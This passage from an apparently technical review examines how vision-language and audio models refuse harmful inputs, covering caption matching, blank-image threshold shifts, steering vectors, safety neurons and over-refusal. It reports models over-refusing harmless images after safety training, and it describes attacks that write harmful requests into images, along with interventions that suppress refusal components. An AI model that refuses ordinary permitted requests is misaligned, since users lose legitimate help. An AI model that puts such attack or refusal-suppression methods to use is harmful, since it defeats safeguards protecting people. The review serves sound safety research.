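The seven scenes also give reason to question the labelling rule. The examples in Xu and colleagues include refusals to describe photographs of a beer, a cigarette and a knife, which most people would call over-refusals. Zhao and colleagues themselves note that knives and alcohol also appear in neutral scenes, such as someone cooking dinner.

LLaVA-1.6 refuses 43% of the captions labelled harmful. If describing a knife is harmful, the model misses the other 57%, and the aim should be to improve on its text behaviour. If describing a knife is usually harmless, most of those refusals are over-refusals, and matching images to captions spreads the mistake to image inputs, which had almost none of it. The training copies the text model's decisions whether or not they are right.

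The evaluation cannot distinguish the two because Xu and colleagues tested toxic images and general vision benchmarks but did not report a refusal rate on harmless images, such as photographs of a kitchen knife or a wine list.

A test by Zhao and colleagues shows that the refusal rate on toxic images can be misleading by itself. They told LLaVA-1.5 to check every image for harmful content and to refuse with a fixed sentence if it found any. The model refused 84.9% of the toxic images, four times the average rate after caption matching, but it also refused 86.7% of the neutral ones. The instruction made the model more likely to refuse without helping it distinguish toxic images from neutral ones. More elaborate methods can fail in the same way. D'Incà and colleagues found that a safety classifier trained on multimodal data made Gemma 3 refuse 90.0% of unsafe images but also 71.1% of safe ones.

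The models may have information about what is in the picture despite their low refusal rates. LLaVA uses CLIP, a vision encoder trained to give images and their captions similar vectors. CLIP produces one vector for the whole image, which LLaVA normally discards. Zhao and colleagues compared this vector with five short descriptions of each category and added an instruction to refuse whenever a toxic category scored above a threshold. LLaVA-1.5 then refused 66.8% of toxic images, with a false-positive rate of 3.2% on neutral ones.

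A small classifier trained on the same vector identified the right category, including "neutral", 88.7% of the time on average. Some rule therefore seems to have a fairly low joint error, as the theorems define it, for these labels, at least on representations from the vision encoder. The unmodified language model does not apply such a rule. But the classifier works by recognising objects, so the dispute over whether a knife or a bottle is enough to make a request harmful applies to it too.

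### Toxic texts in the retrieval collection

Xu and colleagues say that their method transfers the safety mechanism without any safety fine-tuning on the visual modality. This is accurate if it means that the model was not trained on harmful images paired with refusals. But according to their implementation details, the collection of texts for retrieval includes 5,000 toxic ones, so the method does use data chosen for its harmfulness.

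These texts could help in two ways. During training, an image of a gun may be paired with a toxic text about guns, which moves the image's representation towards the region where the model refuses. At inference, the retriever may place a toxic text alongside the image. The model could then refuse in response to that text, even if the image's own representation remains well short of the threshold for refusal. This would be useful in a product, but the refusal would come from filtering the retrieved text rather than from matching representations.

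Repeating the training and tests without those 5,000 texts would show how much they contribute. If the share recovered stayed above 50%, the recovery would be due to matching on captions. If it fell towards LLaVA-1.6's 5%, the refusals would depend on toxic text that covers the harms in question, and a new kind of harm would need new texts.

### From harmless pairs to harmful images

The method is attractive because it trains mostly on harmless pairs, and harmless captioned photographs are more plentiful than harmful ones. But in theory, training on harmless pairs alone does not constrain the hidden states of harmful images unless something about the encoder links the two kinds of image. The results of Xu and colleagues are encouraging, but the toxic texts make them harder to interpret, and Zhao and colleagues note that the standard image collection for this kind of training contains some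 toxic pictures.

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, provide a cleaner test because they added no safety data. Their method, ReGap, applies while only the projector is learning from ordinary captioned images. It adds a penalty equal to the average squared distance between every image vector v and every caption vector t, at the point where they enter the language model. A little algebra shows what the penalty rewards:

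average ‖v − t‖² = ‖v̄ − t̄‖² + spread of the image vectors + spread of the caption vectors

Here v̄ and t̄ are the averages for one image and its caption, and "spread" is the mean squared distance from the average. If the image vectors are 8 and 12 and the caption vectors are 1 and 3, the four squared distances between image and caption vectors average 69, which is 64 + 4 + 1. The language model is frozen, so the projector can lower the penalty only by moving the image's average towards the caption's and pulling the image vectors closer together. In a LLaVA-1.5 model trained without the penalty, image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from one another. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from moving all images towards text in general. This is closer to marginal matching than the use of pairs suggests.

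The table shows the rate of unsafe answers (%) from LLaVA-1.5.

| Test | Text only | With image | With image, after ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with real photographs (HADES) | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| Harmless prompts with generated harmful pictures (MM-SafetyBench) | 2.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 |
| Harmless prompts with harmful requests written in the image (FigStep) | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 |

For harmful prompts with photographs, ReGap closed 39% of the gap between text and images. For FigStep, where the harm is in the image, it closed less than 1%. These results would be expected if the penalty made images interfere less with the processing of harmful text but did not make harmful images recognisable as harmful. A second model, ShareGPT4V, fits this explanation less well, because its FigStep rate fell from 46.9% to 35.1%. Training on harmless pairs can therefore help with harmful images,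 but not reliably.

Yang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.71 between the size of the gap and the rate of unsafe answers across open models. With only five models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance nearly one time in five, so the training experiment is better evidence. Average performance on ten general benchmarks fell from 49.6 to 48.5, but these benchmarks again do not measure over-refusal.

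### Carrying a safety direction between models

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, asked a closely related question about pairs of models instead of pairs of channels. They wanted to know whether a map learned only from harmless texts would correctly carry over a direction that separates harmful from harmless content. The procedure has four steps:

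1. Take 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene, one safe and one unsafe, and average the differences between their representations in a language model such as Llama 3.1 8B. This gives a safety direction, pointing from unsafe to safe.
2. Run 27,000 harmless texts through both this model and the text encoder of an image generator, and fit a map from one set of representations to the other.
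3. Apply the map to the safety direction, and rescale the result to suit the second model.
4. Add the mapped direction to the representation of every prompt that the generator receives.

If the second model's representation of every text equals a linear map W times the first model's, plus a constant, the constant cancels when we subtract one text's representation from another's. W then maps every difference in the first model exactly to the corresponding difference in the second, including the difference between safe and unsafe texts. This assumes that a relation fitted on harmless texts also holds for harmful ones. Suppose the representations have two coordinates and the harmless texts vary only in the first. These texts provide no information about how W should map the second coordinate, so a fitting method that penalizes large weights will set W's weights for it to zero, and a safety direction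 of (1, 3) will lose its larger component.

The test used 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate images. The table shows the percentage of images that either of two detectors flagged as unsafe. The last row uses Llama 3.1 8B as the source and ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large weights.

| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
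| None | 30.7 | 28.6 | 38.4 | 30.4 |
| Random | 28.1 | 29.9 | 22.2 | 17.1 |
| Computed in the generator's own encoder from unsafe data | 8.5 | 9.6 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| Carried over from Llama | 11.0 | 12.4 | 17.1 | 10.5 |

The transferred direction did almost as well as one computed with unsafe data in the generator's own encoder. The two Flux models give the clearest evidence, because a random direction barely affected them. In the other two generators, a random direction also removed many unsafe images, partly by making images match their prompts less closely. Restricting the map to rotation cut the rate for Z-Image-Turbo to 0.2%, but image quality fell sharply.

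This supports the idea that harmless examples can reveal enough of the geometry to carry over a distinction about harm. But the examples are harmless only in the sense that they aren't unsafe prompts. The 27,000 texts come from Wikipedia articles as well as photo captions, and Wikipedia covers wars and crimes. The map may work because such texts vary along directions related to violence. A collection limited to pets and landscapes might produce a worse map.

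The setting also differs from refusals of images in ways that make transfer easier. Both models in each pair receive the same typed text and images are only outputs, so the input channel never changes and no caption can leave out what makes a picture harmful. Poppi and colleagues also add the direction to every prompt, harmful or not, to suppress unsafe content. The generator still produces an image instead of refusing, so the side effect for harmless users is lower image quality rather than over-refusal. An equivalent test for refusals would fit the map on harmless photographs and their captions, then measure refusals on both harmful photographs and harmless ones that resemble them.

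## How the mere presence of an image or recording changes refusal

Matching an image to its caption deals with what the image shows, but even a blank image can change whether a model refuses. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to typed requests that never mention an image. They tested 17 open models on 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. Some of these models can answer with or without reasoning first, and counting the two modes separately gives 22 settings.

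Comparing requests with and without a blank image is an unusually clean test of transfer between channels. The wording is identical, so the correct answer is the same and no caption can leave anything out. The term for pairs with different correct answers in the guarantee for paired inputs is therefore zero, and any change in the refusal rate means the model decided differently on some pairs. The largest increase was in Qwen3-VL-2B, which refused 74.1% of the harmless requests with the blank image, up from 40.0% without it. The largest decrease was in a version of LLaVA-1.5 known as Clean, which refused 29.3% of the harmful requests with the image, down from 61.8%.

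### Telling a moved threshold from lost separation

Zhang and colleagues analysed the refusals with signal detection theory, which describes yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(97.7%) = 2 and z(2.3%) = −2. The separation d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the harmful and harmless requests. The refusal threshold c is a position relative to the midpoint between them, and a lower c means more refusals.

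In the earlier bell-curve example, with centres at 0 and 4 and a threshold of 2, d′ is 4 and c is 0. Lowering every photograph's projection by 1.5 leaves d′ at 4 and raises c to 1.5. We can't tell from refusal rates alone whether the threshold rose or the projections fell, so we use "threshold shift" for both.

The calculation for LLaVA-1.5 Clean looks like this:

| Input | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
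|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 61.8% | 20.9% | 0.30 | −0.81 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Text with blank image | 29.3% | 4.8% | −0.54 | −1.66 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

The image raised the threshold by 0.85 and left the separation almost unchanged. The model still does not distinguish harmful from harmless requests very well, but it now refuses far fewer of both.

The threshold shifted clearly, with a 95% interval that excluded zero, in 17 of the 22 settings. It became stricter in ten and looser in seven. In 14 settings, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests both changed clearly, always in the same direction. Separation fell in eight settings, rose in three and showed no clear change in 11. These results are evidence against refusal depending mainly on the text of the request.

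The shifts go in both directions, so they average almost zero (−0.01) across the 22 settings, but their average size is 0.42. A correction therefore has to be fitted to each model. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why some models become stricter and others looser. Architecture alone does not seem to explain the difference, because the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter while the version trained to reason became looser by about the same amount.

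### Why any image will do

A photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank white image. The shifts in refusal with one fixed photograph correlated at 0.97 with those for the blank image, and the shifts with a rotating set of twenty photographs correlated at 0.93. Where there was a clear shift, changing the size or number of blank images never reversed its direction.

An image also makes the input longer, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with neutral filler text of the same number of tokens. In 11 of the 15 settings where they could compare the two, the filler moved the threshold much less than the image did, or moved it in the opposite direction. In the other four, including Gemma 3 12B, the filler moved the threshold about as much as the image did, or more, so length may explain the image's effect there.

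In most settings the image came after the typed request. Each position in these models can draw only on earlier positions, so the representations of the request's words were identical with and without the image. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of these 19 settings. Comparing the two inputs only at the request's words would therefore have shown a perfect match and missed the change in refusals.

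The image must then act through later positions, where the model is about to answer. Blocking those positions from using the image's vectors eliminated the entire fall in refusals in MiMo-VL and 27 points of the 36-point rise in refusals of harmless requests in Qwen3-VL-8B. The image also shifted the projection on a refusal direction at the last input position, before the model had written anything. This shift predicted 81% of the fall in refusals of harmless requests for LLaVA-1.5 Clean and 56% of the rise for Qwen3-VL-8B. In two of the five models tested, however, refusals changed without a corresponding shift in the projection, so movement along that direction cannot be the whole mechanism.

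### What subtracting an average can restore

A shift common to all requests is the easiest mismatch to repair. A developer can run harmless requests with and without a blank image, average the difference in their representations, and subtract that average from the representation of every input that has an image. This requires no harmful images or labels. It also avoids the base-rate bound, because the same requests are run with and without the image.

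Subtracting an average cannot restore lost separation between harmful and harmless requests. If a correction returned c to its text-only value but left d′ at its value with the image, the refusal rates would be H = Φ(d′/2 − c) for harmful requests and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c) for harmless ones, where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a rate. The table applies these formulas to three of the models. Each cell gives the refusal rate for harmful requests, then the rate for harmless ones.

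| Model | Text only | With blank image | With the threshold restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | 62%, 21% | 29%, 5% | 62%, 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90%, 40% | 97%, 74% | 87%, 47% |
| Pixtral 12B | 48%, 4% | 24%, 4% | 34%, 8% |

The repair is complete for LLaVA-1.5 Clean. For Pixtral, whose separation fell from 1.76 to 1.01, it would recover less than half of the lost refusals and double over-refusal.

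Separation falls when the image moves harmful and harmless requests by different amounts. Suppose harmless requests stay at 0 but harmful ones drop from 4 to 2. If there are equal numbers of each, the average drop is 1, and adding 1 to every position puts the two groups at 1 and 3. The Tamil requests in the earlier example had the same positions, and a threshold of 2 gave error rates of 16%. Adding any other single number would not lower the two rates' total.

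In a test by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 44 of 100 harmless requests without an image and 81 with one. They then subtracted the average change that adding an image made to the model's activations, at one layer and only at the last input position. Refusals fell to 64, compared with 79 when they subtracted a random vector of the same size. The correction therefore removed 17 of the 37 extra refusals. The rest could come from other positions and layers, or from differences between requests that an average misses.

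### Moving image inputs back towards text

Liu, Shang and colleagues offer an earlier and more thorough correction in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. One of their tests pairs 1,110 harmful typed requests with harmless photographs that the model does not need in order to answer. LLaVA-1.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests without an image, 56.9% with a blank image and 61.5% with the original photograph. The blank image alone accounts for 92% of the increase seen with the photograph.

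The correction assumes that an image adds two things to a representation, which are useful information about the picture and an unwanted shift that any image would cause. It estimates the shift from a meaningless image and reverses it:

h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

Here h_o, h_c and h_t are the representations of the request with its photograph, with a meaningless image and as text alone, and α is the strength of the correction. Suppose the projections on the refusal direction are 4 for the text alone, 1.5 with the meaningless image and 1.8 with the photograph. With α = 1, the corrected value is 1.8 + (4 − 1.5) = 4.3. The correction removes the shift of −2.5 caused by the presence of an image and keeps the 0.3 added by the photograph's content.

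Liu and colleagues computed the difference separately for each request or as one direction for a whole dataset. The per-request version reduced LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2%, and the single direction reduced it to 5.4%. For a larger LLaVA model, the per-request version reduced the rate from 31.8% to 0.8%. Since the method changes only the representation, these results are good evidence that the shift suppresses refusals.

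The correction may also do more than reverse the shift. With a blank image, h_o equals h_c, so with α = 1 the formula gives exactly the text-only representation, and refusals should return to the text-only level. But on a second test, using jailbreak prompts that people had posted online, LLaVA's unsafe rate with a blank image fell to 4.2%, below its text-only rate of 12.7%. A likely reason is that the method adds a correction at every layer, even when earlier layers have already corrected its input. That could make the model refuse more in general than it does on text alone.

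Testing the model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would show whether this happened, but the main experiments included none. Accuracy on science questions fell only from 68.0% to 66.1%, so the model had at least not started refusing everything.

### Subtracting the average of coloured images

D'Incà and colleagues measure refusals of harmless images. Their method, MARS, subtracts an average and then uses the text refusal direction to decide which images to push towards refusal. Without the subtraction, amplifying each image's projection on that direction at one layer of Gemma 3 made the model refuse 96.4% of harmless photographs, which showed that the subtraction was needed. Harmless and harmful photographs alike had large positive projections, apparently because they were photographs.

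They measured how well the direction tells the two apart with a separation score:

Sep = average cos(h, r) over unsafe images − average cos(h, r) over safe images

The score was close to zero at first, but subtracting μ, the average representation of images filled with random colours, raised it. These images carry the general effect of visual input without depicting anything, and nobody has to collect or label them.

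Subtracting μ raises this score by shortening the vectors, without widening the gap between the projections of safe and unsafe images. The gap stays the same because the same vector is subtracted from every image, but the cosine also depends on each vector's length. Suppose an unsafe image has a projection of 11 and a safe one has a projection of 9, and both vectors have length 100. The cosines are 0.11 and 0.09, so the score is 0.02. If μ has a projection of 10 and accounts for most of the length, the remaining vectors might have length 5 and projections of 1 and −1. The cosines are then 0.2 and −0.2, so the score is 0.4, although the projections are still 2 apart.

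What the subtraction does provide is a sensible zero point, which the next step needs. MARS computes

s = max(0, (h − μ)·r) r

with r scaled to length 1. An image with a negative centred projection gets s = 0, and the model treats it as before. For any other image, MARS rescales s and adds it to the representation. The length of this push equals the distance from the centred representation to the nearer of two averages, one for texts that the model refused and one for texts that it answered. A slightly positive projection therefore sets off a full push. In effect μ acts as a threshold, and an image that lies further along r than a plain coloured one does is steered towards refusal.

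The table shows results for five models captioning about 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. Before the intervention, no model refused more than 0.5% of the safe images. The last column gives d′, calculated from the published rates. Its values before the intervention are approximate because the models refused so few safe images.

| Model | Unsafe refused, before | Unsafe refused, MARS | Safe refused, MARS | Safe refused, without subtracting μ | d′, before and after MARS |
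|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 2.2, 2.1 |
| Molmo2 | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% | 99.2% | 0.2, 1.9 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% | 63.9% | 1.4, 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 2.0, 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% | 5.3% | 2.3, 2.5 |

For Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, the effect is close to lowering the threshold while separation stays the same. For Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, separation rose considerably. Subtracting a constant cannot produce that increase, so the information must already have been present along the text refusal direction, though the models made little use of it in their own decisions. This is some of the best evidence that a direction learned from text carries over to images. The transfer is incomplete, because the corrected models still described between 21% and 57% of the unsafe images.

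The method also improved refusals on video without any video data. On harmful videos with innocuous questions, the refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL.

General ability hardly changed in four of the models, but Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to modest over-refusal, but the model lost about a quarter of its accuracy, which is substantial. Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of safe images in the captioning test, so that test did not predict the drop. Many exam questions involve diagrams and charts, which may, for reasons unrelated to harm, lie further along r than plain colours do.

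### Steering with recordings and with refusal text

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried the same repair with speech and found that steering vectors computed from recordings made two audio models less safe. They converted harmful questions into synthetic speech and had a language model write a harmless counterpart of each in similar words. For example, a question about making a fake bank statement became one about obtaining an official statement. They used 100 pairs to compute the vectors and 250 to test them.

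The first vector ran from the average representation of harmful recordings to that of harmless ones. Adding it to Qwen2-Audio's representations raised the rate of harmful answers from 51.6% to 84.0%. Lin and colleagues found that harmful and harmless speech occupy separate regions at every layer, whereas the corresponding texts overlap in early layers. They attribute the increase to this separation, which they say leaves no usable path from one region to the other.

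A simpler explanation is that the vector is the exact opposite of the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had already found that text models refuse less when the refusal direction is suppressed, so we would expect more harmful answers if the direction worked normally in speech.

Their numerical evidence for the gap is also weak. Using centred kernel alignment, they report a similarity of 0.06 between harmful and harmless speech and 0.67 for text. This measure subtracts each group's average before comparing the groups, so it cannot show how far apart they are. And if harmful and harmless recordings do lie in separate regions, they should be easier for a refusal rule to tell apart.

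The second vector is better evidence of failure. It pointed from harmful recordings that the model answered to ones that it refused, so adding it should have increased refusals. Instead, Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers rose to 90.8%. The answered and refused recordings may also have differed in topic, in which case the vector would partly encode topic.

SARSteer takes its vector from text and holds the recording constant:

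1. Run each of the 100 harmful recordings through the model twice, once as it is and once with the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that" added.
2. Average the difference between the two representations at each layer. The recording is the same in both runs, so most of what is specific to it should cancel out.
3. Find the ten directions along which harmless recordings vary most, and remove from the vector any component along them.
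4. Add a tenth of the remaining vector to the representations of every request.

If the vector were (3, 4) and harmless recordings varied only in the first coordinate, step 3 would change it to (0, 4). This is meant to reduce over-refusal by leaving alone the features that distinguish one harmless request from another.

Harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio fell from 51.6% to 10.8%, and those from a second model, Kimi-Audio, fell from 15.6% to 10.0%. Lin and colleagues also report a balanced rate, which averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it does not refuse. This rate rose from 70% to 80% for Qwen2-Audio and from 61% to 89% for Kimi-Audio.

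A better-placed threshold alone would not account for the result on Qwen2-Audio, though it can raise a balanced rate without any gain in separation. The model originally refused 62.0% of harmful and 21.6% of harmless recordings, so the separation, d′, was 1.09, and the best possible balanced rate at that separation is Φ(1.09/2), or 71%. Reaching 80% requires a d′ of about 1.7. If the later layers responded uniformly, adding one vector to every request would only move the threshold, so they must respond differently to harmful and harmless speech.

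Gains on newer models were smaller. The rate of harmful answers fell from 42.0% to 31.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni, from 7.2% to 5.2% for Qwen3-Omni and from 34.0% to 30.0% for Voxtral. The models refused at most 1.6% of harmless recordings. Isolating the effect of a recording's mere presence would require attaching a silent recording to typed requests, which Lin and colleagues did not try.

### Refusals in the training data

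Training is one reason an image might change a model's threshold for refusing. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, point out that the data used to teach models about images contain almost no refusals. A model could learn from these data to answer requests that come with images, without losing its ability to recognise harmful ones.

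To test this, they took 2,000 harmless questions about medical images, replaced the answers with a plain refusal, and mixed them with 5,000 ordinary examples. After this training, LLaVA-1.5 7B complied with 5.6% of harmful requests on MM-SafetyBench, down from 96.4%, and 0.2% on FigStep, down from 100%. If the model had only learned to refuse at random, it would have refused about 29% of all requests, the share of refusals in its training data. It refused nearly all the harmful inputs but only 0.1% to 11.6% of ordinary requests about images, depending on the dataset, so most of the separation between harmful and ordinary inputs must have existed before this training.

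The 11.6% came from a dataset on which the original model refused nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the medical examples included many requests to describe an image, so the model learned to refuse some of those too. The proportion of refusals also matters. When refusals made up 2% or 5% of the full image training set, compliance on MM-SafetyBench fell only to about 60%, and compliance on FigStep stayed above 99%.

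Training on purpose-built safety data can make models refuse harmless requests. VLGuard, a widely used training set, has about 2,000 conversations for training models to refuse harmful pictures and harmful questions about harmless ones. After LLaVA-1.5 7B was trained on VLGuard mixed with ordinary data, its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 8.0% to 22.8%. Wang and colleagues found that replacing VLGuard's harmful pictures with random harmless ones made little difference to safety in most cases, which again suggests that the refusals in the data matter more than the pictures.

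The blank-image study includes a LLaVA-1.5 model called Mixed, which had VLGuard in its training mix, and one called Clean, which did not. With the blank image attached, Mixed refused 95.4% of harmful requests, compared with 29.3% for Clean, but it also refused 71.9% of harmless ones, compared with 4.8%. The separation between harmful and harmless requests was almost identical, at 1.10 for Mixed and 1.12 for Clean. On these requests, the safety training greatly lowered the threshold for refusing but did not improve the model's ability to tell harmful from harmless.

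Over-refusal is more severe when the harmless request involves a picture that looks alarming. In *DREAM*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested models on MOSSBench, a collection of such requests. Training on VLGuard raised refusals from 2.0% to 82.0% for LLaVA-1.5 7B and from 4.7% to 67.7% for InternVL2-8B. Both trained models also refused every item in a harmless version of FigStep. In the paper's alternative, a teacher model first lists the risks in the text and in the image separately, and the student learns from the resulting answers and from preference training. LLaVA trained this way refused 16.3% of MOSSBench and 4% of the harmless FigStep items, but it gave harmful answers to 8% of the harmful FigStep items, while the VLGuard version gave none.

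## Whether harmful images and harmful text trigger the same refusal components

Matching assumes that once a harmful picture resembles harmful text inside the model, it will trigger the same parts of the network that make the model refuse text. A developer can also make a model refuse more pictures by adding refusals to its training data or moving its threshold, neither of which requires knowing how the model arrives at those refusals. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for the parts that make models refuse text in ten open vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

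### Separating the picture from the question

Many benchmarks pair a harmful picture with a harmful question, so a refusal could be a response to either. Li and colleagues made 24 versions of each of 472 harmful requests by combining three kinds of typed question with eight image conditions. The question was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity in the image. The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a picture of the harmful scene, and the harmful request written in the image in one of three styles.

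The table shows the percentage of inputs that the models refused.

| Model | Harmful question, no image | Harmful question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, request written in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |
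| Average of all ten | 92.6 | 90.9 | 65.3 | 87.5 |

With the neutral question, every model refused the written request more often than the picture. Domain adaptation theory suggests an explanation. The models can evidently read writing in an image, and they probably represent it much like typed text, in a region where refusal training has already established when to refuse. A picture of a scene may be represented in a region where that training did little to constrain when they refuse.

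Refusal does not always transfer this well to text in images. LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to most of the requests that FigStep wrote in images. Newer models read images better, and their developers may have trained them on attacks like FigStep.

Unmatched representations may also explain only part of InternVL's 31-point gap. A picture can leave out what makes the request harmful. Someone typing at a laptop could be committing fraud or doing the accounts, so the picture and the written request may call for different answers. The selection of requests also raises the refusal rate for text, because Li and colleagues kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. This guarantees an average refusal rate of at least 80% for typed requests. They applied no such filter to the pictures. They also don't report how often the models refused the neutral question about an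 ordinary photograph, so some of the 57.8% could be general reluctance.

Replacing each picture with a typed caption would help distinguish between these explanations. If InternVL refused about 58% of the captions too, there would be little difference between image and caption refusals for better matching to reduce. The older LLaVA-1.6 refused captions far more often than images.

### Neurons that affect refusals of text and pictures

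Li and colleagues then searched for safety neurons. A neuron here is a single number among a layer's activations, and the candidates were neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests the model refused and harmless ones it answered. To check that a candidate influenced refusal, they overrode its activity and compared the effect with that of overriding randomly chosen neurons. They repeated the search after overriding the first neurons they found, because other neurons can take over their role.

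Using typed requests, the search found between 48 and 130 safety neurons per model, with an average of 88, or about 0.01% of the total. Using harmful pictures with the neutral question, it found between 0 and 9. It found none in Gemma-4-31B, even though that model refused more than 90% of the pictures in the search. It also found none in GLM-4.1V, but that model refused too few pictures for the search to find much.

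Overriding the text neurons lowered refusals of harmful typed requests by 43 percentage points on average. It also lowered refusals of harmful pictures shown with the neutral question by 20 points, with a drop in nine of the ten models. Overriding the visual neurons changed refusals of typed requests by about one point and had inconsistent effects on refusals of pictures. It affected refusals of pictures from the collection used to find those neurons but hardly affected refusals of other pictures, so the visual neurons may respond to peculiarities of that collection.

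Some refusals of pictures therefore depend on components the model also uses for text. In Qwen3.5-9B, overriding the text neurons reduced refusals by 33 points for pictures but only 8 for harmful typed requests. One possible reason is that pictures lie closer to the refusal threshold, so the same loss of signal changes more decisions.

In some models, these neurons affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. When Li and colleagues overrode them in Qwen3.5-9B and gave it typed requests, the share of replies containing a stock phrase such as "I cannot" fell about 11 times as much as the share that a judge model classified as refusals.

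A second analysis removed the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs at one layer. For text, the effect on refusals levelled off after about five directions, while for pictures it kept growing up to 50. Li and colleagues conclude that the visual safety signal is spread over many more dimensions. Their figures for Qwen2.5-VL, the only model for which they also removed random directions, support this less clearly:

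| Directions removed | Fall in refusals, text | Fall in refusals, pictures | Fall in refusals, pictures, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 points | 33 points | 11 points |
| 50 | 6 points | 53 points | 25 points |

Removing five directions reduced refusals for pictures by 22 points, and removing 50 reduced them by 28, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions. The first five therefore account for most of the drop. For text, removing even 50 directions left most refusals in place, so the result does not show that text refusal depends on only five directions.

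### Safety neurons shared by text, images and audio

In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result: a small set of safety neurons common to text, images and audio. For each channel, they listed neurons that were highly active on harmful requests but not on harmless ones, then kept the neurons that appeared on all three lists.

Suppressing the shared neurons raised the rate of harmful answers, averaged over several combinations of channels, from 29.1% to 45.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 27.7% to 46.5% in VITA-1.5. Suppressing random neurons changed the rate by about one percentage point. Training only the shared neurons to refuse harmful requests lowered it to 4.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni and 1.6% in VITA-1.5. The training data included harmful text, images and audio, so most of this improvement isn't transfer between channels. The data included no video,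 but Qwen2.5-Omni's rate of harmful answers on a separate video test also fell, from 30.6% to 16.6%. Qwen2.5-Omni refused about 41% of harmless typed requests that sound harmful both before and after training, but Yu and colleagues did not run an equivalent test with images or audio.

The two teams defined and tested safety neurons differently.

| | Li and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
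| Models | Ten that accept images | Three that accept images and audio |
| Definition of a safety neuron | Overriding it makes the model less inclined to refuse | Highly active on harmful but not harmless requests |
| Harmful images in the search | Mostly photographs, with a neutral question | Images from jailbreak requests, with a typed instruction to refuse |
| Main causal test | Override the text or visual neurons as a group | Suppress the neurons shared by all three channels |

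The way Yu and colleagues searched for safety neurons made overlap more likely. They added the same typed instruction to every harmful request, stating that the request was unsafe and that the model should refuse, because jailbreak prompts might not otherwise activate these neurons. They did not add it to the harmless requests, so a neuron that responded only to the instruction could appear on all three lists. The suppression test partly addresses this concern, because the neurons still affected refusals when the instruction was absent.

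The other choice is the test material. The images in their main benchmark combine a generated scene with written text, and the recordings are synthetic speech, so much of the harm is expressed in words. Li and colleagues also found that refusals carry over well when the harm is in writing.

The two results are compatible if a model has one main refusal mechanism, developed for text, that harmful words trigger reliably through any channel and harmful pictures trigger less reliably. D'Incà and colleagues used a text refusal direction to make models refuse harmful images, which is also easier to explain if the channels share at least part of the mechanism.

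A better test would apply both search methods to the same models, using harmful pictures without writing, similar harmless pictures, a neutral question and no instruction to refuse. If refusals of text and pictures depend on the same neurons, the two lists should overlap far more than by chance, and suppressing the shared neurons should eliminate most refusals of pictures. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, overriding the text neurons eliminated about 20 of the 65 points of picture refusals. The rest could come from a separate visual mechanism or from text neurons that the search missed.

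### Whether refusal depends on the question or the image

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect because a blank image alone moved most models' refusal thresholds in their experiments.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests. For most models, the requests in the first study are far above the refusal threshold, so a moderate shift in the threshold changes few decisions. The second study includes harmless requests that sound risky, and many of these are near the threshold. If an image lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation, a refusal rate of 97% rises to 99%, but a rate of 50% rises to 69%.

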